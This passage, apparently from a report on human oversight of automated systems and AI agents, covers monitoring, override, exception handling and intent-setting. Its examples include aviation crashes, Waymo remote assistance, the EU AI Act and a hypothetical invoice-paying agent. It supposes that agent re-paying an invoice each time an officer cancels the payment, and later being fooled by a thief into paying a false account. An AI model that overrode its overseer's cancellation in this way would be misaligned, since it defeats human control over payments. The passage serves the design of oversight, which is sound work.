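| Reversal | Recalls the payment or corrects the accounts afterwards | The thief has emptied the account |

All five depend on notice, time, a working control and a known safe state. Monitoring provides the notice. The officer then needs enough time to see the problem, understand it, reach the control and wait for it to take effect before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose the agent sends the €9,200 at 15:10 and the bank releases it at 16:00. If the officer sees it at 15:30, spends ten minutes on the telephone to the supplier and five more cancelling the transfer, the payment is stopped 15 minutes before its release. If the bank releases payments within ten seconds, even an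 alert officer would be too late, and the company needs a built-in delay or a limit instead. A takeover takes longer still, because a person who has been standing by may have lost track of the task.

Like the hold on an approval, the control has to be outside the agent's reach. Withdrawing the agent's login to the bank, for example, works even if the agent ignores an order to stop. The company should also test the control before needing it.

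A safe state is a condition the system can reach and hold without help. For a car, that could mean stopped off the road, but not in a motorway lane. For the invoice agent, it means that every payment has either been sent and recorded or not sent at all. If the officer cuts off the agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, the invoice will still look unpaid and whoever takes over will pay it again.

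Designers can make monitoring and override easier by choosing actions that people can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, staged changes and recycle bins wherever the task allows. Most agent actions may already be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of agents built by other businesses were irreversible (sending an e-mail to a customer, for example). That is still about 8,000 of the almost one million actions in the sample, and Anthropic could see each action only in isolation.

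People also want to correct an agent without stopping it altogether. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wished they could go back to the step where an error occurred, change that step and let the agent continue from there. An officer who can only shut down the whole system may hesitate to do so over one doubtful invoice when forty others are waiting.

### Nagoya, 1994: two controllers on one aircraft

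On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while approaching Nagoya in Japan. The pilots had full authority to override the autopilot and tried to do so. The sequence of events below draws on *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and on *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, a summary of the accident.

1. The co-pilot was flying the approach by hand. While descending through 1,000 feet, the co-pilot accidentally operated the go-around lever on the throttles. This selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away.
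2. Engine thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above its descent path.
3. The captain noticed the mode and repeatedly told the co-pilot to disconnect it. The co-pilot instead pushed the control column forward to bring the aircraft back down.
4. The crew engaged the autopilot with the go-around mode still active. To counter the co-pilot's pushing, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail, towards its nose-up limit.
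5. Some 40 seconds after the captain had noticed the mode, the co-pilot stopped pushing, the crew disconnected the autopilot and the captain took over.
6. The stabiliser was still set to raise the nose, and nobody was now pushing against it. The nose rose steeply, the aircraft lost speed and stalled, and it hit the ground tail first.

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Pushing the column felt like an override, but it moved one control surface while the autopilot moved another in the opposite direction. To override the autopilot, the pilots had to disconnect it, as the aircraft's manual required. Mode confusion, a false belief about what mode the system is in, can't fully explain the crash, because the captain had identified the mode.

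By the time the crew disconnected the autopilot, doing so was itself dangerous. Disconnecting it left the tail set for a steep climb, and the captain, who then took over, had only moments to discover this.

The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) begins its account of the causes with the accidental use of the lever. According to FlightGlobal, the commission blamed the design of the flight-control computer as well as pilot error and poor training by the airline. The criticism of the design seems fair, because a pilot who wants the nose to go down will push the column, especially near the ground. A safer autopilot would have disconnected when the pilot pushed hard.

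### When neither side gives way

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe such conflicts by defining an agent's authority over a particular resource, such as a robot's steering, relative to another party. This authority has three grades. With *access*, the agent can use the resource but must wait until it is free. With *pre-emptability*, the agent can take the resource from the other party. With a *control guarantee*, the other party cannot take the resource back once the agent has it.

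If both sides have pre-emptability, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely. Suppose the officer cancels the €9,200 payment. The agent then sees that the invoice is unpaid and pays it again, the officer cancels again, and this repeats until one of them fails to respond. The officer's cancellation needs a control guarantee, so that the agent cannot act on that invoice until the officer releases it.

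Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment that set up this kind of conflict. Thirteen people each supervised a ground robot searching for targets. When the robot found one, the operator took manual control to identify it through a camera view. At that moment the experimenter triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure made the robot head back to base on its own. On the screen, the battery icon changed from green to orange, the control mode blinked twice as it changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared.

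Nine of the thirteen operators did not understand what was happening. Eye-tracking data showed they had not looked at the relevant parts of the screen. They kept trying to identify the target while the robot tried to return home. Tessier and Dehais call this attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one task that they don't register other information, including alarms. More alarms would probably not have helped, since the operators had already missed three.

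In a second experiment, with 11 people, the researchers took information away instead. When the battery failed, a message replaced the camera view for four seconds, stating that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine of the 11 immediately gave control back to the robot. The other two understood the message but thought they had enough time to finish before the battery ran out.

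The difference in behaviour was large, but the groups were small and the second experiment had no comparison group of its own. Blanking someone's view while they steer past an obstacle could cause an accident, so a designer would have to be sure that the warning mattered more than whatever the person was looking at.

### When the machine overrules the person

The returning robot overrode its operator. Tessier and Dehais mention that designers let a machine do this when a person's action would break a safety limit, such as the range of speeds and angles at which an aircraft can fly, or when communication with the person fails. They object to the common assumption that the human operator is an infallible last resort.

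Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft is a strong argument for letting the machine take over, because a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn cannot respond to a ground proximity warning. The US Air Force introduced the automatic system on its F-16s in 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which it could still avoid the ground, the computer takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

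The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out while the instructor was still calling over the radio for the student to recover. A rescue like this is good evidence that the system saves pilots, because the flight recording shows where the aircraft was heading and that the pilot was not flying it.

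Pilots might well have rejected a system that interfered often, so the designers ranked avoiding harm to the pilot and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing a collision. The system acts very late, for a few seconds, and only when almost no pilot would want to stay on the same path. A conscious pilot can also cancel the manoeuvre, so the machine has pre-emptability but no control guarantee.

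The same power is dangerous when the machine's information is wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, whereas the F-16 system's recovery is brief. The crews struggled to raise the nose but did not manage to stop the interventions in time. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

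Payment software that blocks an apparent second payment of the same invoice is a much milder case, since a mistaken block only delays the money. But two genuine deliveries may have produced identical bills, so the officer needs a way to lift the block, perhaps with a colleague's agreement to keep anyone from lifting it without thinking.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes both monitoring and override a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

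- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

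The list covers notice, a working control and a safe state, but not time to react, so a system that acts faster than anyone can press the stop button might seem to satisfy every item. The general duty to make oversight effective should rule out such a system, though a court or regulator may have to confirm that.

Under Article 14, oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, and the article does not prescribe one mode for all systems. In one case, it requires something close to approval. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification made by certain remote biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

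Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an employer could not comply by assigning it to a junior clerk who has no authority to stop the system. The organisations must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

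As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In general, the rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

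The rules for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent in any case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it is involved in judging creditworthiness. The finance officer's power to stop a payment would then depend on what the company chose to build and what its bank allows.

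## Exception handling: the system calls a person when it needs one

An officer who watches 600 payments a month looks mostly at payments that need no attention. Under exception handling, the agent makes those payments itself and passes the few it can't settle to the officer. If there are twelve, the officer can spend fifteen minutes on each, calling the supplier where necessary, and finish in three hours. Approving all 600 at sixteen seconds each takes nearly as long and leaves no time to call suppliers.

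An officer who gets so few calls could also look after the agents of several other departments. The main economic argument for this mode is that one person can serve many systems and nobody has to read reports of normal work.

### From the factory office to the control room

The idea is older than computers. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who wanted to make factory management scientific, advised in 1911 that managers receive only condensed reports comparing results with past averages. An assistant would first point out the unusually good and bad figures. The manager could then see how the factory was doing in a few minutes and have time left for policy.

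In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) describe how the idea entered supervisory control in the 1970s, when engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. In 1988 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, described the principle as leaving managers alone while things go according to plan.

Taylor's manager received a summary of everything, with the exceptions marked. Wiener's later version treats reports of normal conditions as clutter, so the manager receives only the exceptions. Under Wiener's plan, the finance officer would therefore miss trends that Taylor's summary would show, such as a rise in payments to new accounts.

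### The steps of a handover

When the €9,200 invoice arrives, a well-designed handover would go like this:

1. **Detect.** The agent finds that the account number differs from the one on file.
2. **Hold.** It sets this invoice aside and carries on with the others. A moving machine may have to reach a safe state first.
3. **Choose a person.** Changed bank details go to the finance officer, a disputed delivery to the buyer who ordered the goods, and either one to a deputy if that person is away.
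4. **Pass on the context.** The officer receives the e-mail, both account numbers and a list of what the agent has already checked.
5. **Receive a decision.** The officer rings the supplier, learns that it has not changed banks, and tells the agent to use the old account.
6. **Resume.** The agent checks that nothing else has changed in the meantime, then pays.
7. **Record.** The log keeps the call, the answer and the result, so that the company can later see which calls were necessary.

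A fixed rule can trigger the system's call to a person. An agent can also call a person when it has low confidence in its answer, which helps only if low confidence is a good sign of error.

People can supply three different things when they answer, and the difference matters most when nobody does.

| The system calls for | What the person supplies | If nobody answers | Example from the invoice agent |
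|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Information that the system may use or reject | The system decides alone | "Are Brandt Paper and Brandt Papier the same firm?" |
| A decision | A choice that the system then follows | The case waits | "Should I pay the new account?" |
| Full control | The work itself | The system stays in its safe state | The officer logs in to the bank and makes the payment |

When the system calls a person to make a decision, the call is an approval request, but only for selected cases. The call is most demanding when the person has to take full control. Drivers who take over from an automated car need time to work out what is going on, even though they can see the road, and people called in by other systems may have less to go on.

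### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis use exception handling. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once.

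Waymo's assistants respond to requests rather than watch the cars. According to the company's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about the practice in 2026, the software matches each request with an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of request. The car keeps control of the driving and can reject the answer. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a common pool. A specialist team handles collisions and talks to the police. Waymo logs every exchange. A car that loses its connection is supposed to find a place to pull over.

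Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, allows its staff to give only information and advice, and requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody responds. May Mobility's assistants can also approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, which is closer to making a decision. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's staff can take full control of a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training.

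Full control also needs a faster connection. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. Waymo argues that delay matters much less for advice, because the car keeps driving itself while it waits. That seems right for most questions, but when the report came out, no federal standard or published research had established a safe limit on delay for remote assistance.

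In practice, a person's advice can become the decision. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes how the car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

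The car did its part of the handover well by stopping and sending the right question. The answer was advice that the software could reject, but the senator's office sees the incident as a reason to doubt that cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path because it detects a cyclist there, as one of Waymo's did in a published video. But if it requests help because it can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

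### How many systems one person can serve

Robotics researchers estimate a person's capacity from two times. Neglect time is how long a system can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. The number of systems one person can serve, called the fan-out, is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each system works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the first system works for nine minutes, the person serves the other nine systems for one minute each, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

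This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the calls arrive in perfect order and the person never pauses. In reality two systems may call together, followed by several quiet minutes. Queueing theory shows what such bunching costs. Suppose calls arrive at random from a large number of systems, one person answers them in order, and each takes a minute on average, with some much shorter and some much longer. If "load" is the share of the person's time that the calls take up, then

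average wait = average call length × load ÷ (1 − load)

At 50% load, the average wait before the person picks up a call is one minute. At 80% it is four minutes, and at 90% it is nine. So a manager who sees that an operator is idle for half the day and adds calls until the operator is busy for 90% of it makes every system wait nine times as long. At 100% the queue has no stable length and keeps growing. (If every call took exactly a minute, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise in the same way.)

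The ten systems in the fan-out example do a little better than this, because a system that is already waiting can't make another call. If their calls come at random, with the same average times, the person is busy about 83% of the time and each call waits about two minutes. With five systems the wait falls to half a minute, and with twenty it rises to ten minutes. Whether ten is a good number therefore depends on how much harm a two-minute wait does. An invoice can easily wait that long, but a car waiting in a traffic lane would block others.

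Sharing a queue among many people makes waits much shorter. If 70 people answer one-minute calls from a common queue at 90% load, the average wait is two or three seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. If each person had a separate queue at the same load, the average wait would be nine minutes. This helps explain how Waymo can answer in seconds with so few assistants.

Outsiders can't work out how close Waymo is to its limit without knowing how often its cars call a person. None of the seven companies told the senator's office how often their staff step in. Waymo did say in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time.

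### The San Francisco blackout

These calculations all assume that calls are independent. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco and many self-driving cars needed help with the same problem at once.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they passed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day. But they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution dating from the company's early operations. Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) states that requests began to greatly exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. that day. Some cars waited at intersections until an assistant replied. The company suspended its service at about 5:55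 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were in ordinary congestion rather than at dark traffic lights. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. during the power cut. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record every incident and that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Still, the hotline calls show that the queue for people who needed Waymo to move a car had also become too long.

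The confirmation request was a sensible precaution for a small fleet, but at a dark traffic light it worked as an approval, because the car waited for the answer. A pool of 70 people can handle a busy evening, but not an event that makes many cars request help at once. Suppose they can answer 70 one-minute calls a minute and normally receive 63. If the rate rises by only a fifth, calls arrive nearly six a minute faster than people can answer them, and after an hour more than 300 cars are waiting.

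Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change is more important, because a person can now inform every car in the area at once instead of answering each one separately. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

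The problem could grow with the fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000. At February's ratio of cars to assistants, 20,000 cars would need about 465 assistants on duty. Better software may reduce the number needed on an ordinary day, but a blackout or an earthquake could still lead every car in the area to request help.

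### Experiments with one operator and several drones

Cummings had studied how one person can supervise many machines long before robotaxis, with military drones. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes the work as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission. A person flying one drone by hand has almost no attention left for a second, so the innermost loop must be fully automatic before anyone can supervise several. In fan-out terms, a drone flown by hand has almost no neglect time.

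They asked 12 people, most of them students or military personnel, to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each participant trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions. The drones flew themselves, and the experiment varied how much help the operator got with the schedule:

- a table of targets and times;
- the same information on a coloured timeline;
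- a timeline that also marked busy periods and recommended changes;
- a timeline on which the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

More help from the system had drawbacks. When the system made explicit recommendations and let operators request delays, they became preoccupied with perfecting the whole schedule. When it fired automatically, they showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer does without checking it enough. Twelve people are too few to show how large these effects would be elsewhere, but automation bias is worrying in a task where a wrong action destroys something.

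In an earlier comparison, Ruff and colleagues (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones by manual control, by consent, or by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, consent produced the best performance and the best awareness of the situation, but the same group found no such difference in a later study. Cummings and Mitchell also object that both studies applied one level of automation to all three loops, which makes it hard to tell which loop was responsible for the result.

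These experiments are weaker evidence about exception handling than the term "management by exception" suggests. In both, the term meant the veto of level 6, so the operator had to look at every action, as in monitoring. Under exception handling, the drones would fire at routine targets on their own and send the operator only the doubtful ones. Four drones are also few enough for a person to approve each action. With forty, even a person who preferred consent could not keep up, and the results might well differ.

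### Stepping in too early or too late

When exceptions arrive in a queue, the system has already selected the cases that need a person. Dekker and Woods studied a harder job, in which the supervisor must also judge whether to intervene. In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", which would let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions instead of directing every flight.

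The system did not exist yet, so the researchers wrote "future incidents", plausible failures within it, and asked working professionals to resolve them. In the study the researchers describe most fully, the participants were four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline). The group received invented pages from future handbooks and worked together, with no time limit, in front of a static picture of a future radar screen that they could draw on.

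In the incident, an aircraft lost its radio near the crossing of two streams of traffic. It had just reported starting to climb, and then its altitude reports failed too. It was heading for its home base but might land at the nearest suitable airport. The group could not agree on what the aircraft would do. Someone suggested asking the airline whether its engine data showed a climb, but a colleague objected that this would take too much coordination.

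They then considered what to do about the other aircraft, beginning with the firmest measure:

- Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. One controller predicted a "mad scramble", and another thought five miles might be twice the distance needed.
- Leave the pilots in charge but have them announce every manoeuvre. A controller busy with an emergency could not listen to all of them.
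- Take control of only the nearest aircraft. Those behind would still be choosing their own paths, and the controller might steer one aircraft into another's way.
- Broadcast a warning. Nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going, so there was little to put in it.

In the end, the controllers talked themselves out of handling the exception, even though that was their job. One asked whether they had to do anything at all. Another suggested that the pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays, although the failure might also have affected the equipment those displays depend on.

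Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention largely determines its form. Early on, a controller does not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so the intervention has to be broad. It slows traffic, adds work and annoys pilots who see no reason for it, and the controller has little evidence to justify it. Later, the controller has better evidence but only enough time to instruct a few aircraft, and has to take a great deal of control over each, which is hard to do while the situation is getting worse.

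Controllers may not learn from experience when to step in. A controller who steps in late and has a fright will step in earlier next time. If nothing then goes wrong, the controller cannot tell whether stepping in prevented an accident or was unnecessary, and so may drift back towards waiting.

The study had only a handful of professionals discuss a static picture, so it can't show how often such dilemmas would arise in a working system. But it set no time limit, which probably made the task easier than the real one, and Dekker and Woods found the same pattern in related studies with storms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure. A 1976 report on newly automated steel plants had already found that supervisors often let faults grow because they did not know how stepping in would interact with the automatic corrections.

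### An anomaly is not yet an exception

Dekker and Woods think that using a threshold to let a computer decide when to call a person moves the dilemma into the machine without resolving it, because a threshold is typically too low or too high. They explain this by distinguishing two things that people loosely call exceptions. An *anomaly* is a departure from what is normal or expected in the process itself, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An *exception*, in their narrower sense, is a judgement that whoever is dealing with the process is not coping, or soon won't be. If both crews have seen each other and one is already turning, the converging paths are an anomaly but not an exception.

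The invoice agent must keep at least €40,000 in the account. Suppose it calls the officer whenever the balance falls below €45,000. One week the balance drops to €43,000, but the agent has already postponed two invoices not due until the following month, and a customer's payment will arrive the next day. The officer gets a call about an anomaly the agent is handling well.

The next month, the agent keeps the balance from falling below €50,000 by paying a dozen suppliers late. Two of them are about to stop deliveries. This is an exception because the agent is handling the situation badly, but the threshold only tracks the balance, so the system doesn't call anyone. A second threshold for late payments would catch this case, but not failures nobody has anticipated. Thresholds measure the process, but whether something is an exception also depends on how someone is responding to it.

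Dekker and Woods would have the machine show that it is having more difficulty before it reaches the limit of what it can handle. The agent might report that it postponed nine invoices this week to protect the balance, up from two last week. The officer could then ask why, suggest moving money from another account, and let the agent continue. With a threshold alarm, the officer is not involved until the alarm sounds and then has to take over all the agent's work.

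They also reject the idea that a supervisor just waits for calls. Effective supervisors look for information about the process and about how others are managing it. All this takes up some of the time that exception handling was meant to save, since the officer again has something to read when nothing has gone wrong. But a weekly paragraph on what the agent found difficult is far shorter than 600 payment records and close to what Taylor's manager received.

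### Where exception handling fits

Exception handling saves little work unless most cases are routine. If the agent refers half of its invoices to the officer, the officer is back to approving payments, and the agent may also have referred the wrong invoices.

The system must also recognise the cases that need a person. A changed account number is easy to detect, because the agent only has to compare two strings of digits, but roadworks are harder. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November 2026, after the cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise some ramp closures and construction zones. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that mistake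 will not prompt it to call an assistant, even when one is free.

Finally, the case has to be able to wait safely for as long as the queue may last on a bad day. The controllers' dilemma was so severe partly because aircraft can't stop in the air while people gather evidence. If the €9,200 invoice is not due for three weeks, however, the agent can hold it at the first sign of trouble, and the officer can take two days to reach the supplier. Early intervention needs much less justification here because the delay does almost no harm.

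## Intent-setting: a person fixes goals and limits in advance

The invoice agent holds a payment to a changed account number only because someone decided beforehand that it should. Under intent-setting, making such decisions is most of the person's work.

People usually decide better when they have time. An officer who gets a payment request at ten to five on a Friday has to rely on whatever is on the screen. The same officer can write instructions on a quiet morning, after looking up last year's mistakes, and ask a colleague to check for gaps. Each instruction also covers far more payments than a single approval does. Two hours spent on instructions for a month's 600 invoices comes to 12 seconds per invoice, less than a quick approval takes, and the next month may need only a few corrections. But a badly worded rule can let through a bad payment every day until somebody notices, whereas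 misreading one request affects only that payment.

Intent-setting combines two of Sheridan's roles, planning and teaching. An officer can plan well but teach badly by choosing a sensible limit and then wording it carelessly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that automation pushes supervisors towards these two roles. The more a machine does alone, the less a person can monitor without losing the benefit of the automation, so the useful work shifts to before the task and to the learning afterwards.

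Managers have long delegated by setting goals and constraints first and judging results later. They can ask staff whether they understand why a rule matters, and staff learn much of what an organisation expects by working there. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no such background, so the person has to spell out more.

### Calling a play

Engineers worked on this problem for military drones long before language models could carry out tasks for people. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described one solution, a system called Playbook, in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). The name comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players know from training roughly what each should do, but adapt to the other team. In Playbook, the person and the machine share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, down to actions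 the aircraft can perform alone.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a play called "airfield denial", an attack on an enemy airfield. The play requires the aircraft to fly in, attack and fly out, and they may have to attack air defences too. After selecting the play, the mission leader must supply the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point. The leader can then press "Finish Plan" and let the software choose the aircraft and routes, or specify any part of the plan in more detail, for example by making the aircraft approach in formation. In the prototype, as few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that it can't make a plan.

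A play is a named plan with gaps, some of which the person must fill. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (2007), Freedy, Weltman and colleagues designed similar templates for people supervising several military robots, including a template for finding and destroying roadside bombs.

Miller lists five ways to delegate, each of which gives the machine a different duty. The invoice examples are new.

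| The person gives | The machine's duty | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | "Avoid all late fees this month" |
| A plan | Follow the steps, whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | "Match each invoice to its order, wait for the due date, then pay" |
| A prohibition | Avoid an action or state, or report that it can't | "Never let the balance fall below €40,000" |
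| A stipulation | Include a particular action or state, or report that it can't | "Pay Brandt Paper in this week's run" |
| A policy | Choose the outcome that scores best against stated values | "Reliable deliveries matter more to us than discounts" |

An agent given only the goal in the first row could pay every invoice on the day it arrives, which would avoid all late fees but might empty the account. An agent given only the plan in the second row would keep waiting for the due date even if a supplier started demanding payment in advance.

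The early prototypes of Playbook handled plans and stipulations, while a separate system handled policies, which military commanders used to rate the importance of requests for network capacity. A commander might rate requests for weather information at 0.2 in general, but at 0.8 if a reconnaissance task needed the information from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software checked the policies, normally starting with the most specific, and applied the first that matched. It could also combine the policies of several people. If a commander rated a request at 0.7 and a superior rated it at 0.5, the software could use the superior's figure or the average, 0.6, depending on what the superior had specified.

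A policy is the most useful of the five when the person can't foresee what will come up, because it ranks outcomes without listing actions. But it also leaves the most room for the machine to get a case wrong.

### Tests with simulated robots and drones

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in a game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. In the first of three experiments, plays raised the success rate and shortened the game when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants performed best when they could both use plays and steer the robots by hand, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

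The third experiment compared eight versions of the controls, some of which restricted how people could give orders. The more flexible versions gave better results with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. One explanation is that choosing how to delegate takes work, and a person with eight robots has no time for it.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, ran a more detailed comparison. Six pairs of young men, all regular video-game players with no military or flying experience, shared three or five simulated drones. Each man had to watch an area for vehicles, mark the civilian ones, track the military ones and fire on any that acquired a gun, while answering chat messages. The pairs worked by hand, with tools that helped manage the cameras, or with three plays. One play was for watching a place and another for watching a road.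 The third locked the cameras on a target and readied a weapon, which a person still had to fire.

| Result | By hand | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Armed vehicles correctly fired on | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time taken to do so in the urban area | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
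| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

The overall difference between plays and manual control could be due to chance. Plays helped with particular tasks, such as marking civilian vehicles, and roughly halved the time to fire in the urban area but not on the road. They made no reliable difference to tracking or reported workload. Participants rated the plays and the camera tools equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, but scored much worse with the tools, so people's opinion of a way of working seems to be a poor guide to how well they do with it.

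The experiments give modest support to plays. The designers built the plays for the tasks in the test, whereas a working agent often gets a task that fits no play. Freedy and colleagues noted that there was little research on people supervising unmanned vehicles, and that delegation might add to the workload or make people slow to switch between tasks. The experiments also tested quick orders in the middle of a mission (the drone scenarios lasted eight minutes), so they give some evidence about whether a shared vocabulary helps, but almost none about whether people make better decisions when they have plenty of time to think.

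### Writing the officer's instructions

AI agents accept ordinary sentences, so the officer can give any instruction without waiting for an engineer to build a play. But Playbook asks for the four details it needs, while an agent may start work on a single vague sentence. The officer therefore needs a form with its own blanks: a goal, limits, priorities for when goals clash, a budget, conditions for asking and an expiry date. A first attempt might read:

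> Pay every valid invoice on the last day that avoids a late fee. Pay only for goods that we ordered and received, and only into accounts that the supplier has confirmed. Give priority to keeping at least €40,000 in the account, even if that means paying a late fee. If there isn't enough money for every invoice, start with the suppliers whose goods we need soonest. Spend no more than €50,000 a day and €500,000 a month. Ask me before any payment above €10,000, and whenever these instructions conflict in a way that the priorities above don't settle. These instructions end on 31 March. After that, prepare payments but send none until I renew them.

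Without the priorities, the agent would have to choose for itself between a late fee and a low balance. The budget caps the loss from any unforeseen fault at €50,000 a day. The instructions lapse on the expiry date if the officer does nothing, so the agent won't keep following the instructions of an officer who left the company a year earlier.

The line about confirmed accounts is ambiguous. The officer meant that somebody should ring the supplier, but when the €9,200 invoice arrives with its new account number, the agent replies to the e-mail and asks whether the number is correct. A thief who controls the supplier's mailbox answers within minutes that it is. As far as the agent can tell, the supplier has confirmed the account. The sum is below €10,000, so the agent follows its instructions as written and pays on the due date without asking the officer.

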